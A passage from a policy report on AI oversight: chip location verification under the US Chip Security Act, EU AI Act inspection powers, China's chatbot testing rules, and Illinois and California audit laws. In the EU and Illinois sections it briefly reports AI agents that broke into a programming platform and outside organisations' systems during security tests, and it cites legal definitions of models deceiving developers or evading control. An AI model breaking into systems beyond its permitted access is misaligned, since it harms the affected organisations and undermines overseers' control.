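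The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that Nvidia itself has called software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop", and that prototypes already run on H100 chips. The trade groups also want proof that the technology works at global scale before Congress requires it. The fund reasonably calls this a catch-22, since nobody can prove that a system works worldwide before deploying it worldwide. The trade groups' objection is stronger against the original bill, which set a 180-day deadline, than against the June text, which requires a study and public consultation first.

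Foster told MIT Technology Review on 12 November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had privately agreed with him. He said their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked about it. The remark is weak evidence on its own because its only source is Foster, a cosponsor of the bill.

Nvidia's products are better evidence. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres, and confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in. Nvidia went further on 30 November 2026, days before Huang's public testimony. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the company will require some overseas AI cloud providers to use the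 tool, so that the Commerce Department can audit which chips they have and where. Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool is strong evidence that location software can be built. It is less clear that such software would work against someone determined to cheat, because so far the tool has run only for customers who chose to use it. Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, which is a small share of the world's AI chips.

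Supporters' cost estimates are low. Transformer cites IAPS research estimating that the software update for Nvidia's chips might cost less than $1 million. IAPS also estimates that the system would need 100 to 500 landmark servers near major data centres, at about $25,000 each per year, for a total of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The total could be lower, because a demonstration on H100s used ordinary Google cloud servers.

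The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University compared the bill's options in September 2026 and found that the signal method was the cheapest, according to Infobae, citing MIT Technology Review. MIT Technology Review also considered it the hardest to evade. CSET's ranking is plausible because software can recheck a chip at almost no cost, whereas an inspector has to travel to every site each time.

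The IAPS figures cover the technology but leave out much of the follow-up work. If 1% of a million chips returned no usable response in a month, someone would have to investigate 10,000 cases. Most would probably be network faults or repairs. BIS would have to deal with the rest, and Transformer describes the agency as extremely short of resources.

The two sides also disagree about how long the work would take. Some critics point out that major changes to a chip's design take two or three years. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, replies that Nvidia's documents show the necessary key is already in its processors. IAPS thinks six months could be enough. The June text doesn't require a location mechanism that needs physical hardware changes, so the estimate of two or three years matters less than it did.

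### The fear of backdoors

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law argues that requiring location features in American chips would create new vulnerabilities in the chips and in the systems that run on them, including those of allied countries. Chinese authorities questioned Nvidia in 2025 about the security of its chips, and Transformer suggests that the bill had added to their concerns. Nvidia replied that its chips contain no backdoors (hidden ways into a system) or kill switches (ways to turn it off remotely), and that both would be a bad idea.

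In a delay check, the chip signs a number and sends it back, which doesn't require anyone to read the customer's data or be able to turn the chip off. Even so, each addition to a chip's software gives attackers more to study, and a foreign customer can't easily confirm that an update does only what Nvidia claims. A government register of chips and their users would also be a target for foreign spies, as the training reports proposed in 2024 would have been.

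Critics had a stronger case against the original bill than its supporters usually admit. The bill would have required Commerce to study ways of verifying what chips compute and of modifying illegally acquired chips, and to mandate any such mechanism it judged appropriate. The June text no longer names either method for study, although Commerce could still study any other method it thinks suitable. Commerce would not have to require any method it found.

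Supporters cite the bill's wording on kill switches as a safeguard. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a draft as prohibiting features that could weaken a chip's security or disable it without due process. The June text is weaker, stating only that nothing in the section directs Commerce to require a kill switch, a geographical lock or anything that meaningfully undermines cybersecurity. The section doesn't forbid these features, and it leaves the department's other enforcement powers unchanged.

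Foreign buyers may avoid tracked chips whatever the technical merits. If enough did, the bill would help Chinese suppliers such as Huawei and leave more of the world's computing power outside American control. Transformer notes that Huawei is still far behind in quality and scale, which limits this risk for now. The June text tries to offer buyers something in return by asking Commerce to recommend looser export rules for chips with security mechanisms.

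China's protests are weak evidence of a security flaw, because a working system would cut off some of China's chip supply. When American lawmakers moved in July 2026 to add the bill and two other chip measures to the defence act, Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The reaction of buyers in Southeast Asia and the Gulf would be a better guide to what the bill might cost Nvidia.

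### The defence act and licences to operate chips

By 4 December 2026 the bill had cleared the last known obstacle to its inclusion in the annual defence act. Eastland reported that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had approved it the day before, after House and Senate leaders had. Her anonymous sources described the changes to the bill as minimal. The text of the defence act had not yet come out, and neither house had voted on it. Congress has passed the act every year for half a century, but the White House often asks for changes at this stage. A year earlier, Nvidia had lobbied successfully, with White House support, to keep another chip bill out of the act.

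Eastland describes the measure as requiring "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism", which suggests that inspections and statements may still satisfy it. If the June deadlines stay the same and the president signs in late December, Commerce would report to Congress by late July 2027, propose rules by late September and issue the final rules by the end of the year.

The Chip Security Act would at best reveal a diversion after it had happened. The chips would keep working in China, and American officials would have to rely on prosecutions or on cutting off the companies responsible. Foster plans to introduce a separate bill in 2027 that would go further. It would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, and each chip would have to verify its licence before going online. Reuters described an earlier version of the idea in 2025, under which a chip without a proper export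 licence would not start up.

A smuggler can defeat a location check by keeping the chip disconnected, but a licence check of that kind would make a hidden chip of little use, because it wouldn't start without a valid licence. The same feature would make the backdoor objection much harder to answer, because whoever controlled the licences could decide which data centres abroad kept running. A foreign hospital or bank that depended on such chips would have to trust the American government not to withdraw its licence in a dispute, and trust the licensing system not to fail. Foster, whose party will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, expects the smuggling allegations against Megaspeed to strengthen support there for stricter checks. Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and Nvidia customer, denies breaking export laws.

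## Inspecting models and software: the EU AI Act and China's filing rules

The European Union's AI Act gives officials powers over developers rather than chips. The furthest-reaching is the power to demand a model's source code. China requires companies to pass a set of tests before offering a chatbot to the public.

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them, through its AI Office, since 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Commission. The Act also covers developers outside the EU that offer their models there, and requires them to appoint a representative in the Union.

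Under the Commission's guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language. Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm to health, security, fundamental rights or society. The Commission has been reviewing the 10^25 threshold, according to its overview *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

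### What developers must report and record

Under *Article 52* of the EU AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. Suppose the American developer in the earlier example, with its planned run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, wants to sell the model in Europe. The run passes 10^25 FLOP on its third day, but the developer knows this in advance, so it must notify the Commission within two weeks of settling the plan. The Commission could therefore learn of the run before it starts, while the cancelled American rule would have collected notices only four times a year.

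The developer can argue in its notification that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the stricter duties apply. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The developer must then wait six months before asking for a reassessment.

Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation that covers training, testing and evaluation results. They don't have to file it, but they must have it ready in case the AI Office asks. They must also publish a summary of the training data and adopt a copyright policy. Some open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty, but not those with systemic risk.

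Article 55 adds four duties for developers of models with systemic risk. They must test the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attackers. The article doesn't prescribe particular tests and leaves much to the Code of Practice.

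### The Commission's powers, in order

The Commission's lightest formal power, under Article 91, is to request a developer's documentation or any other information it needs to judge whether the developer complies. It must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information it wants and the deadline. The AI Office may talk to the developer before the Commission sends the request.

The next step is to evaluate the model itself. Under *Article 92*, the AI Office can do this if the developer's answers were not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can do the evaluation itself or appoint independent experts. It can demand access through the kind of interface customers use, or through "further appropriate technical means",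 including source code.

In July 2026 the Commission specified what that phrase covers in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*. Evaluators may get the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, the ability to inspect and change the system's state while they use it, and every level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can set a minimum connection speed, so that a company cannot nominally comply by offering an interface too slow for serious testing. It can also make the company turn off logging of the evaluators' activity. The fullest access allowed is close to what Brundage and colleagues require for their AAL-3 audits, but it applies to one model and one evaluation and does not include continuous monitoring.

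It is less clear whether officials may evaluate a model before its release. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that they may. Article 92 doesn't mention release, but the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. However, developers have to notify the Commission before or during training, and Article 55 covers risks that arise from development. The implementing regulation also lets the Commission block a launch in urgent cases, which would make little sense if its authority began only at launch. The Commission can probably examine a notified model that is about to go on sale, but it has much weaker authority over a model that a company keeps for its own staff.

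*Article 93* lets the Commission require a developer to mitigate systemic risk if an evaluation of its model raised "serious and substantiated concern" about that risk. The Commission can also tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the only condition is that the measure be necessary and appropriate. A developer can offer commitments instead, which the Commission may make binding.

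The Commission can go further and block a launch before it opens formal proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and it makes an initial finding that the developer has broken the Act. A company could challenge this power in court, because neither of the two articles on which the Commission based its regulation mentions keeping a model off the market. They authorise the Commission to set arrangements for evaluations and safeguards for proceedings over fines.

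Fines back up all of these powers. Under *Article 101*, the maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. The same maximum applies to companies that withhold information or access, although *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives 1% for them. The difference matters because a lower maximum would make it cheaper to refuse an inspection than to fail one.

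To fine a company, the Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently. It must also send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, and each step in an investigation restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years.

### Source code and trade secrets

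A frontier model's weights can be its developer's most valuable asset, and a competitor with the source code and training records could save years of work. The Act lets officials see all of this, but Article 78 binds them to secrecy. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes a graded system in which the most sensitive information goes to the fewest people. Authorities can get the full documentation, companies that build on the model get part of it, and the public gets a summary of the training data.

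Outside experts are a weak point because the people best able to evaluate a frontier model have often worked for, or hope to work for, one of the few companies that make them. The implementing regulation requires the Commission to examine an expert's ownership, staff and funding, and any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. The Commission must also check the expert's security before the appointment. The developer can object to an expert but cannot veto the appointment.

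Secrets can also leak to a rival through a case file. If the Commission uses one company's documents in a case against another, the accused company has a right to see them. Its own staff get redacted copies. Only named outside lawyers and technical experts may read the originals, normally under strict terms. The company that supplied the documents must mark what is secret and, if the Commission asks, justify each claim. If it doesn't, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential.

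A developer cannot use trade secrecy to refuse the European Commission's own evaluators, so secrecy claims mainly limit what the public and competitors can learn. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warned that, under the EU AI Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, companies may claim secrecy for quite basic features and so frustrate the Act's transparency duties.

Legal safeguards do less to prevent theft, as with the American training reports. The risk is lower when evaluators work on the developer's own servers than when they take away a copy of the weights, and the regulation permits both. The rule on logs keeps the company from learning the test questions and training its model to pass them, but with the logs off, the company also can't check what the evaluators copied.

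### What the Code of Practice asks of outside assessors

The Act does not require companies to hire an auditor for a general-purpose model. Provisions for outside assessment are in the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta has not. Signing is a way to show compliance with the Act, and companies that don't sign must show it by other adequate means.

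The Code's safety chapter requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test each new model for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. A company can skip the outside tests if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It can also skip them if it searched early and found no suitable evaluator, for instance after a public call that stayed open for 20 business days, but it then has to allow for the added uncertainty. After release, the company should give a reasonable number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable versions of the model.

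By the time of release, a signatory also gives the AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards. It must review its safety framework at least once a year to check whether the framework is adequate and whether staff have followed it. An adequacy assessment and a compliance audit would cover the same two questions, but the company does this review itself.

Under the Code, the outsider examines a model, whereas a compulsory annual audit examines the company's conduct and falls due even if the company has released nothing. A company that releases a series of modest updates, and judges each one similarly safe to the last, could go a long time without an outside test under the Code. The EU's Digital Services Act requires auditors of large online platforms to sign a statement every year on whether the company kept its promises, but the Code has no such requirement. However, evaluators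 who try to make a model help with a cyberattack may find a danger that an auditor of paperwork would miss.

The Code also gives companies a reason to sign. Christoph notes that signatories can expect more trust from the Commission and fewer questions than non-signatories. This is a sensible way to ration a small staff's time, but it means a company can get lighter supervision partly by signing.

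### Enforcement since August 2026

Before it had formal powers, the AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with developers. The European Commission describes these as its "first tool of choice" and keeps the formal powers for cases where talking isn't enough.

The formal requests began within weeks. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, dates them to 24 August 2026 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which fell on the weekend when Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, announced the requests on LinkedIn. The letters were titled "Simple request for information". Article 91 obliges developers of general-purpose models to answer a simple request, and Article 101 allows a fine if they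 don't. For some other kinds of AI system, companies may ignore such a request.

The Commission sent two sets of questions. According to Mondaq, one went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had not joined the informal dialogues. The other asked about security, monitoring after release and independent outside evaluations, and went to companies including developers of some of the most advanced models. The Commission has not named any of the companies. Arab48 (2026) reported that some were Chinese, and that the Commission was still reviewing the replies in October.

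The figure of 30 companies therefore probably overstates how much attention went to dangerous capabilities, because the larger set of letters was about copyright and training data. The question about outside evaluations still matters because it shows the AI Office checking whether companies follow the part of the Code that leaves the most room for excuses.

The requests followed incidents over the summer. *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (The Star, 2026) reports that in July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into a popular platform for programmers during a security test, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into the systems of three outside organisations. At a press briefing on 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that developers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could in extreme cases recall a model. *EU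 droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before. Regnier's remarks do not commit the Commission to a recall, however, and under the Act an evaluation would normally come first.

The Commission may not yet be ready for many evaluations. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that it is still building secure environments for testing the most advanced models itself. According to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, the Commission does have a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser. It has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. These channels could matter a good deal, because an employee may know about an undeclared model that appears in no document.

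Staffing is the tighter limit. Christoph wrote in May that the unit overseeing models with systemic risk is small and that the pool of qualified outside evaluators is even smaller. He cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. In 2026, lawmakers also made the AI Office responsible for AI systems that a company builds on its own model and for AI inside the largest online platforms. A small team can read reports and send letters to every developer, but it could probably run only a few evaluations a year with the full access that the regulation allows.

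### China's filing and testing rules

China regulates what companies offer to the public, regardless of the compute used to build it. The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also runs the country's internet censorship. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms could influence public opinion or mobilise people have had to file them with the CAC within ten working days of launch. A filing describes the service and the type of algorithm, and includes the company's security self-assessment. The CAC published the first 30 entries in August 2022, from companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. The public entries are brief, and the CAC does not publish the self-assessments.

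Generative AI came under stricter rules on 15 August 2023, when the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect. A service offered to the public that could influence opinion needs a security assessment, an algorithm filing and, in practice, the CAC's approval before launch. The company applies to the CAC's provincial office, which passes the case to the national one. An app that merely connects to a model already on the national register needs only a local registration. The measures don't cover a company that develops or uses a model without offering it to the public in mainland China.

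China's cybersecurity standards committee set out the tests in February 2024, in *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*. A national standard based on this document took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. It sets these pass marks:

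| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to questions covering all 31 risks | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

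Under the rule in the last row, a company cannot pass by blocking every sensitive word. The model may refuse no more than 15 of 300 questions that it should answer. Some of these questions are about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so the model has to discuss these subjects in an approved way.

The company writes its own question bank and may run the tests itself or hire someone to do it, so the pass marks would be easy to meet if nobody repeated the tests. But the Financial Times reported in July 2024 that CAC officials were also testing models, putting batches of questions to those from ByteDance, Alibaba and smaller companies. One company failed at first, was given no clear explanation, and spent months adjusting its model.

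According to official counts, 302 generative AI services had completed the national filing by the end of 2024, and more than 700 by the end of 2025. The numbers show that approval has become routine, but they are little evidence of protection from catastrophic risk, because the tests concern content. Under the 2024 document, developers should pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but it sets no test or pass mark for any of these.

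The Chinese state also counts computing capacity. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology put the country's AI computing power at 788 exaFLOPS (7.88 × 10^20 operations per second) in June 2025, about the peak speed of 790,000 H100s. In May 2025 it published a plan to give computing resources standard identifiers, so that customers can find and combine capacity from different operators. The plan is meant to make better use of the chips, but the identifiers would also help officials see where large clusters are. The generative AI rules set no compute threshold and do not require anyone to report a training run.

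### What each state can see

| | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Notice of models above 10^25 FLOP; a risk report by launch from signatories of the Code; no approval needed | Test results and a security assessment for public services that could influence opinion; approval needed in practice |
| After release | Incident reports, answers to requests, evaluations; power to recall | Inspections; explanations of training data and algorithms; power to suspend a service |
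| Inside the company | Source code, weights and staff-level access for a specific evaluation; weak reach over models used only in-house | Filing rules leave out research and internal use; security laws give the state other ways in |

China's regulator learns more than the EU's about an ordinary chatbot before launch, but the EU can examine a frontier model's dangerous capabilities in far more depth. Neither set of rules gives officials reliable information about a powerful model that its developer hasn't released. This gap is serious because a company may use its best model internally for months before selling it, and a model can do damage during a test, as the summer's incidents showed.

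Both systems could serve purposes other than safety. Censorship is a stated purpose of China's system. The first group on its list of risks includes content that harms the country's image or calls for an end to the socialist system. If another country copied China's pre-launch testing without the list of forbidden opinions, a later government could still add one.

The EU's rules are harder to use this way because the Commission has to give reasons and companies can go to court, but some risk remains. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that providers of the most advanced models must address "harmful manipulation" and threats to fundamental rights. These terms are broad enough for an official to press a company over lawful political content. A list limited to risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control would leave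 less room for that.

Industrial advantage is a more realistic worry in Europe. Most of the companies whose weights the Commission could inspect are American, and the EU openly wants stronger AI companies of its own. Passing secrets to Mistral would be illegal and hard to hide in an evaluation the developer knew about. Selective enforcement would be easier, since the Commission chooses whom to question and does not publish the names. It could address suspicions of bias by publishing, after a delay, which companies it examined and why.

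Chinese law also requires officials to keep trade secrets confidential, but the National Intelligence Law obliges companies to support state intelligence work, and a foreign developer would have little hope of stopping the state in court. Officials have simpler ways to favour domestic industry. Reuters reported in November 2025 that they had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips.

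## State audit laws: Illinois and California

From 2028, Illinois will require AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year, which neither the EU nor China does. California has made rules for AI auditors but doesn't require anyone to use one, although the state government now proposes to require outside checks. Both states started with safety laws that rely mainly on developers' reports about themselves.

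### Duties the three state laws share

California passed the first of these laws, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in September 2025. New York followed with the RAISE Act, and Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) in early July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the Illinois law closely follows the definitions and thresholds of the other two.

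All three apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", which must also have had revenue above $500 million, including that of their affiliates, in the previous calendar year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* counts the operations used in later training, including reinforcement learning, together with those in the original run. It therefore covers a developer that stays under 10^26 in each phase but exceeds it in total. The abandoned federal rule might have missed such a developer. Under the revenue test, a new laboratory with billions in investment but few sales would escape the audit however large its model was.

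The laws are about catastrophic risk, which Illinois defines as the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) gives New York's threshold as 100 people and adds a test of $100 million in computing costs. Those figures appear to come from the RAISE Act as New York's legislature first passed it, before amendments brought it closer to California's law.

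A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. When it releases a new model, it also publishes a transparency report, which summarises its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. California and Illinois also ask for summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models that a company uses internally. Illinois expects a summary every three months unless the company specifies another reasonable schedule. Officials in the EU and China have no comparable source on unreleased models. However, the developer writes the summary, and nobody outside the company has to confirm it before it goes to the state.

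Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours in Illinois and New York, and within 15 days in California. Illinois defines the term narrowly, so a serious incident that injured nobody could go unreported. If an AI agent breaks into another company's servers, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face in July 2026, the developer has to report it only if someone was hurt, the harm reached a catastrophic scale, or the model deceived the developer to get around controls in a way that clearly raised catastrophic risk. The last case excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it.

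SB 53 also protects whistleblowers and requires the state's technology department to recommend updates to the law every year, according to the Governor of California (2025). The California Legislature exempted incident reports and internal-use assessments from public records requests, and Illinois did the same.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the thinking behind SB 53. Companies hold most of the technical knowledge, so the state trusts them to design their own safeguards and then checks their claims. SB 53 relies much more on trust than on checking. New York's legislators dropped an audit requirement from the RAISE Act during negotiations, and Latham & Watkins (2026) note that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act has a counterpart to the Illinois audit.

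### What an Illinois auditor examines

A large frontier developer must hire an independent third party every year to check its compliance with Section 10 of the Act, which requires it to write and follow a framework, publish transparency reports, send in the internal-use summaries and make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The audit duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

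The statute limits the audit to that section, although Levi and colleagues describe it as covering the Act's obligations in general. The 72-hour deadline for incident reports and the whistleblower protections are in other sections, so auditors don't have to check them. An auditor would still look at how the company handles incidents internally, because every framework must describe this.

The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the Act. To protect its secrets, the company may require the auditor to read the documents on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The Act doesn't specify whether "materials" include the model itself. An auditor might reasonably ask to repeat some of the company's tests, since reading a result on paper doesn't show whether it is true. The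 company could reply that its records are enough to show compliance with Section 10. Rerunning tests is part of the second of the four assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed, and the Act doesn't clearly require an audit at that level.

The auditor's report must state whether the company has "substantially complied". If there are material deviations, the report must describe and explain them and recommend how the company could improve its compliance. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have enough authority to do their jobs. This assessment could be the most useful part of the audit, because a company can publish a sound framework and then let the head of product overrule the people who apply it. An outsider would see that only by reading internal decisions and talking to staff.

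In the rest of the report, the auditor lists the people involved in the audit, their conflicts of interest, the methods they used and the kinds of information they saw. The lead auditor signs the report. Unless the company redacts these details, a reader can tell a review of 20 policy documents from one that included test logs and interviews.

### Who sees the report, and what a violation costs

The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so a company that hired its auditor in late 2028 might not have a report to publish until well into 2029.

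Companies may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it. This is reasonable for the public version, since a list of a laboratory's security weaknesses would help a thief.

Redaction is harder to defend in the copy that officials receive. If the agency or the attorney general asks to see the report, the Act gives them access "with redactions". The company must keep the unredacted report while the model is deployed and for five years afterward, and the Act exempts any unredacted copies the state holds from public records requests. The drafters evidently expected officials to obtain an unredacted copy sometimes, perhaps in a lawsuit, but gave them no simple right to it. The audited company therefore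 decides, at least at first, how much of the report its regulator can read.

The disclosure statement that large developers must file from 1 January 2027 will give officials a little more information. It names the company's contacts and, if the company is privately held, everyone who owns at least 5% of it. The developers also share the cost of administering the Act, so the agency doesn't depend entirely on the state budget.

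The agency can impose a penalty of $1,000 a day, after a hearing, for a missing or false disclosure statement. Only the attorney general can enforce the audit, framework and incident-reporting duties, by suing for a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. A large developer can incur a penalty by skipping the audit, hiding an incident, making a misleading statement or failing to follow its own framework. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $3 million about every 80 minutes. The EU could fine the same company up to 3% of its turnover, or $600 million. The state's penalties are unlikely to deter a leading laboratory. One that expected a thorough audit to cost more than $1 million might save money by paying the first penalty instead, though it would have to do so publicly and explain the missing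 report to customers and investors.

### How a developer with a weak framework could pass

The Act requires a framework to describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including dangerous capabilities, safeguards, outside assessment and the security of model weights. It sets no minimum standard for most of them. The company chooses the thresholds at which it will treat a model as dangerous, and the auditor checks that the company has described and acted on them.

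One developer might promise that outside biologists will test every new model with its safety filters off, and that it will hold back any model that gives a novice measurable help towards a biological weapon. Another might define a dangerous model as one that could run an entire weapons programme without human experts. It might promise only to give each new model a 100-question quiz, and to use outside evaluators when it considers them helpful.

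In March the first developer releases a minor update without the biologists' test because the biologists are busy. Its auditor reports a material deviation, and the attorney general can sue. The second developer runs its quiz on schedule, finds that no model comes near the threshold, and gets a clean report. The first company is probably safer but has the worse audit, so its lawyers may well advise it to promise less next year.

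Several parts of the Act limit this. A company that weakens its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It must also explain how it incorporates national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. Evasive explanations will become harder to write as those standards develop. If the second developer told the public that its quiz reliably detected dangerous models, the attorney general could sue over a misleading statement, although the Act protects statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A framework so vague that it described no approach would arguably fail the audit.

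All this gives outsiders something to criticise, but it doesn't give the auditor a standard to apply. Even the auditor's recommendations are about "ensuring compliance", so nothing requires the auditor to mention that the requirements being audited are too weak. An auditor who thought so could still say it in the report, at the risk of annoying the client.

### When the developer hires its own auditor

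An Illinois developer chooses its auditor, negotiates the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm again. To protect the auditor's independence, the Act bars either side from having a financial interest in the other and bars fees that depend on the result. These rules stop a company from buying a clean report outright, but they do little to stop an auditor from softening a finding to keep the client, because the company can decline to renew the contract without breaking either rule. The Act doesn't limit how many years an auditor can stay or explicitly ban auditors from reviewing work they helped the company do.

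The small size of the market makes the problem worse. An accounting firm with hundreds of clients can lose one without much harm. Very few companies train models above 10^26 FLOP and earn more than $500 million a year, so an AI auditor that upsets one of them may lose a large share of its potential business. It may also lose access to models its researchers want to study, which could matter to a non-profit as much as the money.

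Rif Saurous, who works at the evaluator METR, told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories so that the laboratories will keep working with them, CalMatters reported. The remark is good evidence that this pressure exists, because METR had nothing obvious to gain by admitting it, but CalMatters doesn't report that METR ever changed a finding as a result.

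An investigator can depend on a company's money without receiving an audit fee, as METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack shows. The inquiry used about $400,000 worth of tokens, the units AI companies use to charge for their models. Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that METR ran it on credits paid for by OpenAI, whose agents were under investigation. Such credits don't enrich the investigator, and few non-profits could easily find that sum elsewhere. But a company that supplies the credits can limit how far an investigation goes by deciding how many to supply.

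CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes evaluators as people who audit systems on behalf of the companies that create them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) goes further, saying that AI safety claims rest entirely on tests run by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. This is slightly overstated, since government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute also test models. The federation proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit evaluators and help fund them, so that they depend less on the companies they examine.

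### California's rules for auditors

California has tried to regulate auditors first. On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813, which together determine who may audit AI systems and who may claim the state's endorsement. Neither law requires developers to get an audit.

From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone in California from selling or carrying out a "covered" AI audit without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. According to Mondaq, a covered audit is one that assesses the controls, processes or systems that an AI model needs in order to comply with state law. Applicants list the California laws they audit against, their certifications, their services and their working procedures. Because this information mostly describes the business, registration is weak evidence that an auditor is competent. An auditor who checks a Californian company only against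 Illinois law may not need to register.

The independence rules are tighter than those in Illinois:

- An auditor may not take a job if a financial, business, employment or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity.
- It may not evaluate its own earlier work.
- It may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, held material responsibility at the client for the subject of the audit.

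The 12-month rule is meant for people who leave a laboratory's safety team and return to audit it. It doesn't cover auditors who later join a laboratory they audited. An auditor who hopes to work for the client has a reason to be lenient, although the first rule might apply to someone who already had an offer. People in this small field change employers often. *Trust but Verify* discloses that one of its co-authors has since joined Anthropic and that one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

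A registered auditor must keep its reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. Each report must cover the audit's scope, results and limitations, whether the client followed its own internal safety standards, and how to fix any deficiencies. The agency can investigate violations, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. The law deems licensed accountants to meet some of the independence and reporting rules.

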